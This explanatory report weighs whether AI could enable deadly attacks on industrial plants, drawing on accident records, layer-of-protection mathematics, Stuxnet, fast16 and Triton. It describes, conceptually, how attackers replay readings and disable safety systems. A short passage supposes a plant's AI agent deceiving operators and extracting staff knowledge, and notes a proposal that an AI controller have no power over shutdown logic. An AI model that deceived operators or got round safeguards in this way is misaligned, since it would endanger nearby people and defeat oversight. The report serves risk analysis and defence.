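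Beck gives 171,000 deaths for the dam, which failed after a typhoon in 1975, but about 26,000 of those people died immediately and the rest died in the epidemic and famine that followed. The Bhopal figure of 20,000 is a long-term estimate. The list has 4,056 deaths for Chernobyl, while other studies estimate more than 200,000. The list is also incomplete, and it seems to include one accident at an Indian gas plant in November 1990 twice. It draws mainly on databases of chemical and energy accidents, which may be why it includes no accidents at waterworks.

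Of the 21 accidents that killed 100 people or more, only six happened at a plant, a fuel depot or a power station. Eight involved pipelines, and most of the others were at mines, wells and offshore platforms. Many of the deadliest accidents therefore happened outside the plants that fears about AI mostly concern.

A typical plant disaster kills tens of people. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 in 1974. One at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, killed 30 and injured about 3,000 in 2001, and one at a refinery in Texas City killed 15 in 2005. The highest toll on the list for a chemical plant in a developed country is 76 deaths, in Japan in 1972.

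The death toll depends heavily on who lives nearby. In 1984, two weeks before Bhopal, a disaster at a liquefied gas depot in San Juan Ixhuatepec, near Mexico City, killed about 650 people, or 550 by another count. Poor families had settled around the depot, as they had around the plant in Bhopal. Between 2001 and 2010, the average accident on the list killed 107 people in industrialising countries and 24 in developed ones. To explain the gap, Beck points to crowded settlements near plants, weak regulation and poor emergency care. But national wealth accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in death tolls, so most of it probably comes from the particulars of each site.

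Most chemical incidents are too small to appear on a list like this. In *JRC Annual Analysis of chemical accidents in the media 2017-2018*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Wood (2019) counted 801 incidents in the world's media in 2017. Wood classed 800 events in 2020 as having "limited impact", and fewer than 40 percent of those had any reported effect on health. People evacuated or took shelter in 28 percent of all events that year, which is one reason a leak often injures few people. Business Report describes a year in the United States with over 100 major chemical incidents and dozens of deaths, an average of less than one death per incident.

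An attack might well kill more people than the average accident, because an attacker can choose the plant and would presumably pick one that could do a lot of harm. The accident record is more useful as a rough guide to the upper end of an attack's death toll. In forty years, only one chemical plant on the list had an accident that killed thousands of people, and nearly everything at that site was wrong. Dozens of deaths are a much more realistic fear than thousands, though forty years is a short time to observe such rare events.

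### What a worst-case estimate measures

In the United States, plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must estimate how far a worst-case release could reach and how many people live within that distance. The population count can be very large near a city, but it is not a forecast of deaths.

*Offsite Consequence Analysis*, guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defines the worst case as the release of the largest quantity from a single vessel or pipe that gives the greatest distance to an "endpoint". For a toxic gas, the endpoint is a concentration that someone could breathe for an hour without irreversible harm or symptoms that would make escape difficult. The concentration at the edge of the area, where the gas is thinnest, is therefore well below a lethal one. According to EPA's *How must an owner estimate the population when defining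 off-site impacts?*, the plant then counts everyone living in a full circle whose radius is the distance to the endpoint.

Most people in the circle would be unharmed even if the release happened. EPA's *Communication with the Public*, which advises plants on answering their neighbours' questions, says the distance should not be described as a "public danger zone". Gas usually moves with the wind, so it reaches only part of the circle. The calculation assumes nearly still air, which is uncommon and probably wouldn't last long enough for the gas to travel the full distance. In the calculation, plants must also ignore active safeguards, such as alarms and pressure relief, that might limit the release. If the chemical is flammable, it is more likely to disperse harmlessly or burn than to explode.

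The danger is generally greatest within half a mile of the plant. If people were spread evenly across the area within five miles of it, only 1 percent would live that close.

The distances are uncertain. Estimates from different models of the same release can easily differ by a factor of two, and in some situations by a factor of ten. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, so the number of people inside is even less certain than the distance.

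The estimate is sometimes too low. It assumes that only one vessel fails, but a fire or explosion could involve several. A river valley could channel a heavy gas much farther than it would travel over flat ground. EPA also mentions runaway reactions that continue for hours and expose people for longer.

Ignoring the active safeguards is pessimistic for an accident but more realistic for a deliberate release, because an attacker may have disabled them. The full count of residents would still be a large overestimate of the deaths, because the wind would carry the gas in only one direction.

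### The layers-of-protection calculation

A plant's layers of protection act in order: process controls, then alarms and the operator, then the safety instrumented system, then relief devices. Containment, such as walls around tanks, scrubbers or flares, then catches or destroys what escapes. Emergency response comes last and can only reduce the number of people hurt.

To check whether these are enough, engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, set out the mathematics behind it. The expected number of disasters per year is the number of dangerous faults per year, multiplied by the probability that every layer fails when a fault occurs. If the layers fail independently, that probability is just the product of the separate ones:

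$$\text{disasters per year} = \lambda \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

Here λ is the frequency of the fault and each *p* is the chance that one layer fails when the plant needs it. Suppose a control fault creates dangerous pressure once in ten years. The alarm and operator fail to deal with it 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system and relief device each fail 1 time in 100. The disaster frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one in a million years.

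The company compares this figure with a target it has set for that kind of disaster. If the figure is too high, engineers add another layer of protection, often a new function of the safety instrumented system. The further the figure is above the target, the more reliable the new layer has to be.

The same calculation applies to an AI agent that runs a plant badly but means no harm. Suppose the agent causes the dangerous fault every year instead of every ten years. The plant can then expect a disaster every 100,000 years. If the operator has also come to rely on the agent's account of the plant, and so no longer catches its mistakes, the plant can expect one every 10,000 years. No competent engineer would accept that hundredfold increase in risk, but the remaining layers of protection still stop nearly all of the faults from becoming disasters.

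A deliberate attack changes the calculation much more. The attacker causes the fault, so its natural frequency no longer matters. If the attacker also deceives the operator and disables the safety instrumented system, only the relief device is left, and it fails 1 time in 100. The risk rises from one disaster in a million years to one in every hundred such attempts. Ten such attempts a year would cause a disaster about once a decade.

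This 1 in 100 applies only to attackers who have already created the dangerous pressure and defeated both digital layers, which very few are likely to manage. But it is the chance that a relief device fails at random when facing a danger it was designed for. If the attacker finds a danger that the device doesn't cover, the chance of failure is close to 1. A disaster in this calculation means that the hazard has occurred, for instance that a tank has burst. Whether dozens of people die depends on what was in the tank and who was nearby.

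### Why independence fails under attack

As with the stages of an attack, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Engineers take care to ensure this for ordinary breakdowns. The international standard for safety instrumented systems strongly recommends keeping these systems completely separate from the process controls, including their power supplies, so that a worn-out sensor in one system has no effect on the other.

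An attacker can cause both failures on purpose. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industrial control systems* makes the general point that engineers designed these systems to withstand random failures of one or a few components, and that focused attacks are different. Two random failures rarely happen in the same hour, but someone who has broken into a plant can cause both at once, and what they learn getting past one safeguard may help them with the next.

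The data link that many plants have between the two systems weakens the separation further. According to Tantawy and colleagues, it lets an attacker try to reach the safety system through the control system as well as directly. Let *B* be the chance that an attacker takes over the control system, *S* the chance that a direct attack on the safety system works, and *L* the chance of crossing from the first to the second. Leaving out attacks that go in the opposite direction, their formula for losing both systems becomes:

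$$P(\text{both}) = B \times (S + L - S \times L)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 1 in 10 and *S* is 1 in 100. If the systems aren't linked, *L* is zero and the attacker takes over both in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. If a link gives the attacker a 50 percent chance of getting across, the attacker takes over both in about 1 of every 20. The link makes the risk about fifty times higher, although neither system has become less reliable in the ordinary sense.

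The paper also shows that better hardware can't make up for poor security. If a plant's safety system can fail no more than 1 time in 100 when it is needed, a 2 percent chance that an attacker has disabled it exceeds that limit, even if its parts never wear out.

Engineers have records of how often valves stick and sensors drift, but no comparable records of how often attacks succeed. Tantawy and colleagues say that methods for quantitatively estimating the security of a safety system are not yet well developed. The usual analysis leaves attacks out, which amounts to treating their probability as zero. An operator's estimate that a disaster should happen once in a million years may therefore be a good one for accidents, but it is almost no help in judging the risk of sabotage.

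### Commands that wreck machines

In 2007, before anyone had discovered Stuxnet, a US government research centre called the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent to its controls. The experiment, known as the Aurora test, suggested that a cyberattack on a power station could destroy equipment as well as switch it off.

However, the laboratory staged the test on a generator it had installed for the purpose. The researchers knew the equipment, and no operators were trying to stop them. They also destroyed only one machine, and a broken generator does not release toxic gas. The test is therefore good evidence that software can destroy equipment, but weak evidence about how many people could die.

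Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have done similar work on other equipment. In NBC Los Angeles' *'Cyber-physical attacks' fueled by AI are a growing threat, experts say*, MIT engineering professor Stuart Madnick describes simulated laboratory attacks that burned out pump motors and caused explosions. He says a plant can usually restart quickly after an ordinary cyberattack, but replacing custom-made parts takes weeks or months. An explosion can also damage neighbouring units and hurt people.

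The MIT group also has a project at the university's co-generation plant, which produces electricity and heat. According to the Department of Energy, the project aims to identify equipment that a coordinated attack could damage and help operators protect it.

Madnick concludes that insufficient motivation is "the only thing really keeping bad things from happening". That may be about right for damage to individual machines, but it is too strong for mass deaths, because burning out a motor on a laboratory bench doesn't require getting past a plant's other safeguards. In a working plant, losing a pump might lead to a dangerous reaction, but it might also trigger a shutdown that keeps everyone safe, even if the owner faces a large repair bill.

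### Safeguards that software can't switch off

Suppose engineers in the earlier example replace the safety instrumented system with a second mechanical device that is just as reliable and fails independently of the first. The accident risk is still one disaster in a million years, but an attacker who causes the fault and deceives the operator now faces two mechanical devices, which fail together only 1 time in 10,000. Two plants can therefore have the same calculated accident risk while one is a hundred times more exposed to an attacker who can defeat every digital safeguard.

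Industry has been replacing traditional electro-mechanical devices with software. MIT News reported in 2019 that plants rely on software extensively, and that in some cases it carries out almost all safety-critical functions. A computer can detect combinations of conditions that a spring-loaded valve can't, and *Consider the consequences*, a paper on the physical effects of cyberattacks, notes that computerised control has reduced injuries and deaths. Removing computerised control to stop hackers could easily kill more people than it saved. A more sensible aim is to keep at least one adequate mechanical safeguard against each danger that could kill many people, and to maintain it properly, which the Bhopal plant failed to do.

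The same reasoning applies when an AI system runs the plant. Koelemij (2026), who has more than 45 years of experience in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that a controller should never be its own final layer of protection. He writes that AI can optimise a process and advise its operators, but should have no power to change shutdown logic or suppress a safety function. He contrasts this with most current AI safeguards, such as safety training and output filters, which try to make the system behave well. Process engineers instead assume that every operator, sensor and program will eventually be wrong.

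This argument comes from engineering practice, and Koelemij doesn't test it, but its advantage is that it holds whether the AI is mistaken, hacked or misaligned. It helps less against outsiders who misuse AI, because they aren't limited to the authority the plant's owner has granted and will try to take more. Attackers have reached a safety instrumented system at least once, at the Saudi plant in 2017. The rule works against them only if the separation is physical, since an attacker may be able to change a permission setting.

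An even better option is to remove the danger, which engineers call inherently safer design. They replace a hazardous chemical with a harmless one where possible, and otherwise keep less of it on the site. In the hierarchy Koelemij describes, these measures come before any added layers of protection. Storing less of a chemical limits how bad a disaster can be, whoever or whatever causes it, whereas a relief valve makes one less likely.

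Bhopal is again the clearest example of the danger of storing large amounts of a toxic chemical. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese chemical companies wouldn't store methyl isocyanate in large tanks. The Bhopal plant was running at a quarter of its capacity and still had about 40 tons of it in one tank. If the plant had held only a small fraction of that amount, the same neglect of the scrubber and the flare would probably have killed far fewer people.

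EPA notes that a plant that stores less of a chemical may need more frequent deliveries, which put more trucks carrying it on local roads and create more chances of a small leak during loading and unloading. Some products also have no safer substitute for a dangerous ingredient. Accepting more small leaks in exchange for a smaller worst case may not reduce the total deaths expected from accidents. The exchange looks much better as a defence against someone trying to kill as many people as possible, because such an attacker is interested only in the worst case.

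## Stuxnet: what it did, what it took and what it shows

In the Aurora test, researchers wrecked a generator they had installed themselves. Later that year, someone secretly installed Stuxnet at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and the attackers interfered with the plant's machines for about three years. Stuxnet is the best-documented case of sabotage through an industrial control system, so it is the best evidence of what such an attack requires besides code.

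### The plant at Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in tall tubes called centrifuges, which turn faster than the speed of sound. Pipes join the centrifuges into groups called cascades, which had 164 machines each at the time. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design and kept breaking. Iran put up with this because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Ralph Langner, a control-system specialist whose team analysed the attack code in 2010.

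A protection system kept each cascade running when some of its centrifuges failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the pipes so that workers could replace it. Cutting off several at once made the pressure rise in the others, so Iran added more valves to let out the excess gas. The protection system resembled a safety instrumented system, but it was mainly meant to protect equipment and keep up production. Langner notes that engineers usually reserve the term "safety system" for systems that protect people or the environment.

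### Two ways to break a centrifuge

The first generation of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges through their protection system. It closed valves so that gas could flow into a cascade but not out, and it kept the pressure-relief valves shut. It recorded the plant's normal readings beforehand and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the operators and the alarm software saw normal operation.

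According to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*, this version was in development by November 2005 and in use by November 2007. It could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure keep rising. Langner thinks the attackers took great care to avoid that, because Iranian engineers would easily have found the cause of such a sudden loss. The code monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack early. It was probably meant to strain the rotors, the spinning parts, so that they would break prematurely and seem to have failed by chance.

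It is unclear how well this worked. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* says Stuxnet silently sabotaged centrifuges for about a year before the later phase, but Langner treats the effect of the first version as unknown. The attack depended so closely on the plant's layout that a small change could have made it useless, and over time Iran did change the number of centrifuges in a cascade.

In 2009 the attackers switched to a much simpler method. About once a month, the new version either ran the rotors too fast or slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds and may break each time. Stuxnet suspended the plant's own control program during the attack, so any screen that displayed the speed would have kept showing the last normal value. This version needed no recording, because a rotor's speed is normally constant.

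Langner says that nearly every publication on Stuxnet wrongly attributes the replayed readings to the speed attack. The replay, the most famous trick in the case, was therefore part of the version that may have done little damage.

The second version was also easier to notice, because workers could have heard a whole cascade slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. This version didn't interfere with the protection system, although the attackers already had code that could. Langner takes this as further evidence that they didn't want to destroy everything at once.

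### Getting in, and the discovery

Natanz kept its control network separate from the internet, so somebody had to carry the first version in. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a Dutch mole installed it in autumn 2007.

The attackers seem to have lost that kind of access by 2009, because they gave the new version ways to copy itself across a local network and through USB sticks. It also exploited Windows flaws that had no fix yet and carried stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. The security company Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers had targeted between June 2009 and May 2010 (McCaney, 2011, *Symantec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilities*). That fits Langner's view that Stuxnet reached the plant through contractors,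 whose laptops were easier to infect than anything at Natanz and who carried those laptops past the guards and plugged them in.

Stuxnet eventually infected about 100,000 computers around the world. Langner attributes this to contractors, who carried it to their other clients, and to remote connections between companies. He says the popular explanation, that a programming error let it escape from Natanz, is impossible because the code on the plant's controllers had no means of spreading. The attackers evidently expected some of this spread, since infected computers sent reports back to them. But they had no way to stop the attack. When Iran's telecommunications provider blocked their connection in August 2010, Stuxnet kept running without it, as they had designed it to.

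VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, discovered Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, after it had spread beyond Natanz and made other computers crash. Someone had submitted a sample of the first version to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company had understood it. On 16 September 2010, Langner and colleagues announced that the target was Iran's nuclear programme, which for months few people had wanted to believe. Iran acknowledged an attack that November, according to Morton's history of the case.

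Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) concluded that Stuxnet's final goal was to reprogram the plant's controllers and hide the changes from the operators. Most accounts name the United States and Israel as the attackers, and senior US officials later described the operation to the New York Times.

### The damage and the delay

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The Cato Institute gives a similar figure, as much as 10 percent of Iran's enrichment capacity. Langner also counted about 9,000 centrifuges for the summer of 2010, of which only 4,000 were running and the other 5,000 were spares.

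Centrifuges broke at unusually high rates in late 2009 and 2010, according to a chapter published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. But they had always broken often. By some estimates, up to 10 percent broke in normal operation. Langner adds that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

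Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about two years, while *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) puts the delay at less than three months. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how fast Iran would have enriched uranium if nobody had interfered.

The large stock of spares supports the lower figure, since Iran could replace 1,000 broken machines without waiting to build more. Langner puts more weight on confusion, because the attack made the engineers doubt that they could run their own plant. Langner also notes that Iran took over ten years to reach a stage that Pakistan reached in two. But Iran's troubles with centrifuges may have started as early as 1987, so Stuxnet can't explain most of that gap. Zetter's Zero Day reports that the engineers still distrusted their computers after Stuxnet was discovered. That distrust was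 a real setback, but it is hard to convert into months of delay.

Stuxnet killed nobody, and its makers didn't design it to. Langner calls it a "low-yield weapon", meant to shorten the lives of centrifuges without being detected. He estimates that destroying all the running centrifuges at once would have delayed Iran's nuclear program by no more than two years, because Iran had spares. Even destroying them all would probably have harmed few people outside the plant, since centrifuges hold their gas at close to a vacuum.

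The Natanz attack is therefore good evidence that attackers can damage a real process and subvert a digital protection system. It provides almost no evidence about the last stage of a deadly attack, the exposure of many people.

### An older sabotage program

For sixteen years Stuxnet appeared to be the first program of its kind. In April 2026, SentinelLabs, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, disclosed a sabotage program named fast16. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it dates back to 2005 and tampered with the results of high-precision calculations.

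SentinelOne could only guess which calculations the program altered, but Symantec identified them the following month. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, the program altered simulations of explosions, and everything about it suggests that its target was research on nuclear weapons. It never touched any machinery, but it copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who suspected a faulty computer and tried another would have got the same wrong answer.

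David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter Zero Day that Fast16's target was probably Iran. The article names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely source, and SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence that the malware may be American. Albright thinks it could have wasted a lot of the engineers' time and lowered their morale. Symantec is less sure it had that effect, because an expert might have noticed the inconsistent results.

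Zetter Zero Day disputes the claim, made by The Hacker News and others, that fast16 was a forerunner of Stuxnet. The only known copy of fast16 dates from August 2005, and by that November the makers of Stuxnet were registering the internet addresses it would use. If the same countries were behind both, the two programs were probably parts of one campaign.

The political scientist Lindsay described Stuxnet in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) as the first known computer attack to do physical damage across a border. That description still holds because fast16, though slightly older, damaged only calculations.

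More importantly, fast16 was created more than twenty years before its first public analysis, so there may well be other cases that outsiders haven't heard of. According to the Hertie School's *Stuxnet revisited*, Lindsay has since revisited Stuxnet and argued that secrecy limits what scholars can learn from it. An attack that killed dozens of people would be much harder to hide than a corrupted simulation, although investigators might mistake it for an accident.

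fast16 also complicates the idea that software can't affect a mechanical safeguard, because engineers use software to design things. But Albright highly doubts that its false results would have found their way into real equipment. The engineers would have seen that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why.

### Whether Stuxnet favours attackers

Many people took Stuxnet as a sign that the internet would help the weak against the strong. Lindsay breaks this view into three claims: the internet gives weaker countries a new advantage, attack is becoming easier and defence harder, and anonymity undermines deterrence.

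Lindsay thinks Stuxnet supports the opposite of each of these claims. Two powerful states used it against a weaker one. Turning a computer intrusion into a working weapon was so complicated that defenders had a better chance than people assumed. Such attacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, presumably because a state that fears open war has more reason to act in secret.

Slayton reaches a similar conclusion by looking at costs. Slayton argues that a fair comparison subtracts what each side spends on an operation from the operation's value to that side. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. The largest expense was intelligence, since much of what an engineer knows about running a plant is never written down, let alone stored on a computer. The attackers needed spies on the ground to get this knowledge, and using spies is expensive and risky.

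The attack may still have been worth its cost. Slayton's longer article, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, estimates that both sides valued what was at stake, Iran's nuclear programme, at about a hundred times what they spent. At those stakes, halving the cost would hardly affect a government's decision. Lower costs matter more to groups that want to attack but can't afford to.

Building Stuxnet took a state's resources, especially for intelligence, infiltration and testing. But Langner argues that states are not the only ones who could carry out such attacks, because Stuxnet's methods are general and later attackers would choose easier targets. Ordinary power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an attacker could accept less precision and reliability in exchange for many more targets. Langner also predicted that the method for planning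 such attacks could "ultimately be implemented in algorithms", which is close to what people now fear from AI.

Lindsay and Slayton are mainly explaining a precise attack on a secret plant, while Langner is warning about cruder attacks on ordinary ones, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Others have tried such attacks, as Langner predicted, but Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (August 2026) finds that cyber-physical attacks have stayed rare and most attempts since have ended as nuisances. It attributes this to attackers' lack of engineering knowledge, which supports Slayton's explanation more than Langner's warning.

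### Which of the inputs AI could replace

**Software flaws.** The Windows flaws that Stuxnet exploited impressed security researchers most, and they are the part of the attack an AI could most easily supply today. AI models have become good at finding software flaws, partly because the work is entirely digital. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes a tight feedback loop between training an AI and using it in this domain. Stolen certificates are harder to supply because someone has to break into the company that owns them, but this is also ordinary hacking.

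Stuxnet's developers needed to understand the equipment at Natanz as well as find flaws. Langner found that Stuxnet exploited no unknown flaws in the controllers and instead used features that the manufacturer had built in. An AI could learn some of what it needed to know about such equipment from manuals.

Writing **code for obscure equipment** used to require rare specialists. The analysis of a program called fast16 provides some evidence that AI can help with such work. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found fast16 in 2019 and tried for years to decipher it. He and a colleague then turned to AI and worked out that it was corrupting precise calculations. They still had three possible target programs, and it took Symantec's researchers, with help from nuclear experts, to settle the question. Taking a program apart is also easier than writing one that has to work the first time in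 a plant its author has never seen. Even so, it looks as though AI could largely replace these specialists.

**General engineering knowledge.** An attacker has to know how a machine can fail. The weakness of centrifuge rotors was no secret, and Langner doubts that the attackers needed much research to find it. AI models already know a lot of textbook engineering and can explain it to a beginner. Help Net Security argues that these attacks have been rare because few attackers had the knowledge, and that AI is starting to supply it. But its main example is the intrusion in which Claude recognised an industrial system that the attackers failed to get into, and recognising such a system takes much less engineering knowledge than breaking it.

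AI can only partly help an attacker learn about the particular site. It can read stolen files and public material. In 2008, Iran carelessly released press photographs of the president touring Natanz that showed the control-room screens, and Langner used such images to reconstruct how the plant worked. But he could compare them with the attack code, which an attacker starting from nothing would not have.

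An AI still could not learn what the engineers never wrote down unless someone told it. The attackers also had to keep their knowledge up to date. The makers of fast16 adapted it to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and sometimes added an older version after a newer one. Symantec's researchers suspect that the engineers were switching back to older versions in the hope of better results, and that the attackers were getting regular intelligence about these changes.

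**Replica equipment.** Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested Stuxnet on a working copy of an Iranian cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. Zetter's *Zero Day* reports that a sabotage test in the United States succeeded in early 2006, and that President George W. Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results.

An AI can't supply centrifuges or uranium gas. It might replace some of the testing with a simulation, as in the water-treatment research, but someone would still have to check the simulation against real equipment as it breaks. An attacker who skips this check can still attack, but will be much less able to predict what will happen.

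**Human help with access.** An AI couldn't have walked into Natanz, but it might have tricked or paid someone who could. The attackers also relied on contractors' computers, which an AI could probably have broken into over the internet. At the many plants that now allow remote maintenance, an attacker may not need anyone on site. Of all the inputs that AI can't supply directly, this is the one whose absence seems least likely to stop an attack on an ordinary plant.

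**Time and the backing of a state.** Stuxnet took about two years from the first signs of development to its installation, and the attackers were still revising it in 2009. AI would shorten the programming considerably, but not the wait for a mole to get inside or for a replica to be ready. It would also save only the money spent on programming. If that were a third of the total cost, to take an invented figure, the attackers would still have to pay the other two thirds.

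A state can also provide things other than labour and knowledge, such as uranium gas, spies and protection from arrest for its staff. Cary and Cebul say that preparing with full knowledge of the process, as Stuxnet's makers did, is the most strenuous but surest way to attack a plant. The alternative they describe is to fill gaps in that knowledge with guesses and automated searching, as the attackers did in the 2016 Kyiv blackout. AI would probably help more with this second approach, because AI models can guess well from incomplete information.

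An AI agent that a plant has installed would need no help with access, but it would still have no replica to practise on. It would also have to get any unwritten knowledge from the staff, perhaps by asking for it during its normal work.

### What a deadly attack could do without

Stuxnet makes an attack look harder than it would be for someone who didn't mind being discovered, because much of its complexity was there to keep it hidden. According to Langner, the attackers would only have had to "sit and wait" during the first kind of attack to cause catastrophic destruction. Someone who wanted to kill people would need to stay hidden only until the damage was done, so they could leave out some of the most difficult parts of Stuxnet.

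In other ways Natanz was an unusually easy place to do damage. The attackers only had to break fragile machines that were already breaking. They didn't have to release anything into a neighbourhood or defeat safeguards meant to protect the public. They could also fail and try something else, because the engineers saw nothing unusual if an attack had no effect or broke only a few rotors. Someone attacking a chemical plant would have fewer chances to retry, since a single shutdown could expose them.

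## Sabotage of industrial systems since Stuxnet

In 2017 a shutdown did expose a group of attackers, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It was the second shutdown they had caused there, and nobody had suspected an attack after the first. The case, known as Triton after the attackers' program, is the most serious in a fairly short public record:

| Date | Target | Suspected attacker | Physical effect | Why it went no further |
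|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 2014 | German steel mill | Unknown | Severe damage after a blast furnace failed to shut down properly | Unclear, since the attackers may not have intended damage |
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian power companies | Russian military intelligence | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Crews switched the power back on by hand |
| December 2016 | Substation near Kyiv | Russian military intelligence | Part of the city without power for about an hour | Crews restored power, and code aimed at protective equipment failed |
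| June and August 2017 | Saudi petrochemical plant | Russian government institute | Two emergency shutdowns | The attackers' code contained an error |
| June 2022 | Iranian steelworks | A group that many link to Israel | Molten steel spilled and started a fire | The group says it took care to protect people |
| January 2024 | Heating company in Lviv, Ukraine | No firm attribution | Over 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days | Engineers restored the heating |
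| December 2025 | Polish wind and solar farms and a heating plant | Russian state hackers | Some control devices ruined, but no outage | The farms kept generating, and security software protected the heating plant |
| Reported 2026 | Israeli food plant | Iranian state-directed group | Refrigeration compressors destroyed | The attack affected only the refrigeration |
| July 2026 | Small British generator | Reportedly hackers linked to Iran | Four days offline | The generator was too small to matter to the grid |

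### Triton

The attackers seem to have entered the Saudi company's business network around 2014. They later crossed into the OT network and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety instrumented system. From there, they could change what the safety controllers did. A physical key switch on the controllers could have blocked such changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them.

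In June 2017 the safety system shut down part of the plant, and the people who examined it blamed a mechanical fault. In August several safety controllers shut down more of the plant at once, and this time investigators found the malicious program. Each controller runs the same calculation on several processors and compares the results. An error in the attackers' code made the results differ, so the controllers brought the plant to a safe state, as they do after any internal fault.

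In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it held responsible. A US indictment of one of the institute's employees, unsealed in 2022, alleges that the program was meant to let the attackers damage the plant and injure people nearby, and that they later tried and failed to hack an American company that owned similar refineries.

The attackers did not need to touch the safety system just to stop production. FireEye, a security company that investigated the case, found that they already had a foothold in the ordinary control system. FireEye thought they had probably shut the plant down by accident while still developing a way to do physical damage. With control of both systems, they could have done as much damage as the plant's mechanical safeguards allowed.

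The New York Times reported in 2018 that investigators believed only a mistake in the code had prevented an explosion, which probably overstates how close the attackers came. Disabling a safety system causes no disaster until something else goes wrong. In the earlier example of a pressurised tank, losing the safety instrumented system alone would raise the expected rate from one disaster in a million years to one in 10,000 years. The attackers would still have had to push the process into a dangerous state, keep the operators from stepping in, and find a danger that the relief devices didn't cover. Nobody has published any code from the attack that would have done this. The attackers may have had it ready and never used it, or they may not have written it yet.

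Triton does show that a well-prepared state team can reach a safety system and change its programming. It also weakens the argument that an attacker gets only one chance at a plant, because these attackers lost nothing from the first shutdown and had about two more months to work on their code.

### Power cuts and heating failures

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian power companies took over the operators' screens and switched off dozens of substations. Crews drove to the substations and switched them back on by hand. The companies took much longer to repair their remote controls, which the attackers had sabotaged before they left. The attackers understood the grid well, but power was fairly easy to restore because they had only switched the substations off.

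The Kyiv blackout a year later looked like a smaller version of the same thing, but in 2019 the security company Dragos argued that it was meant to be much worse. The code was also written to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before an electrical fault can destroy it, but a programming error prevented this. Had it worked, crews who restored the power without noticing might have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. If Dragos is right, the attackers in Kyiv were trying to remove a safeguard eight months before investigators discovered Triton, which also failed because of faulty code.

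An attack on energy supplies could probably kill people most easily in cold weather. The temperature was below freezing when the heating failed in Lviv in January 2024. The attackers in the Polish case also struck in midwinter, and one of their targets was a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. They tried to wipe its computers with malware, but security software blocked it.

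Their other main targets were more than 30 wind and solar farms. The attackers cut off the farms' communications with the grid companies, but the farms kept producing electricity. Poland's prime minister confirmed that the country had stopped the attack, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid in December 2025*. Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which agency they worked for. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, cites the attack as a warning about small generators scattered across a grid.

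Wiping a heating plant's computers could leave many people without heat, but making the plant itself dangerous would take much more. No public information about the Polish case suggests that the attackers had a way to do that.

### Two steelworks

The evidence for the German case is a short passage in the 2014 annual report of the Federal Office for Information Security, the government's cybersecurity agency. Attackers entered a steel mill's office network and from there reached its production systems. Control components began to fail, until workers could no longer shut down a blast furnace in the normal way, and the plant suffered "massive" damage. The agency judged that the attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial controls and steelmaking.

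The agency did not say that the attackers meant to break anything. Robert Lee, who wrote the kill chain paper with Assante, and his colleagues pointed out at the time that the damage might have been unintended. The attackers could have been spies who disturbed the equipment by exploring it, as Havex reportedly did. The agency named neither the mill nor a culprit, so outsiders can't tell whether the damage was intended.

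In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published security-camera footage from an Iranian steelworks. It shows workers leaving the area before a machine spills molten steel and a fire starts. The group said it had carried out the attack carefully to protect innocent people. The company said it had foiled the attack and that its production line was undamaged, which is hard to reconcile with the footage.

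If the footage is genuine, hackers started a fire that could have killed anyone standing beside the machine. Any deaths would probably have been limited to a few workers, because molten steel doesn't spread through a neighbourhood as toxic gas can. The attackers seem to have had some choice about whether anyone died.

### Oldsmar and the British generator

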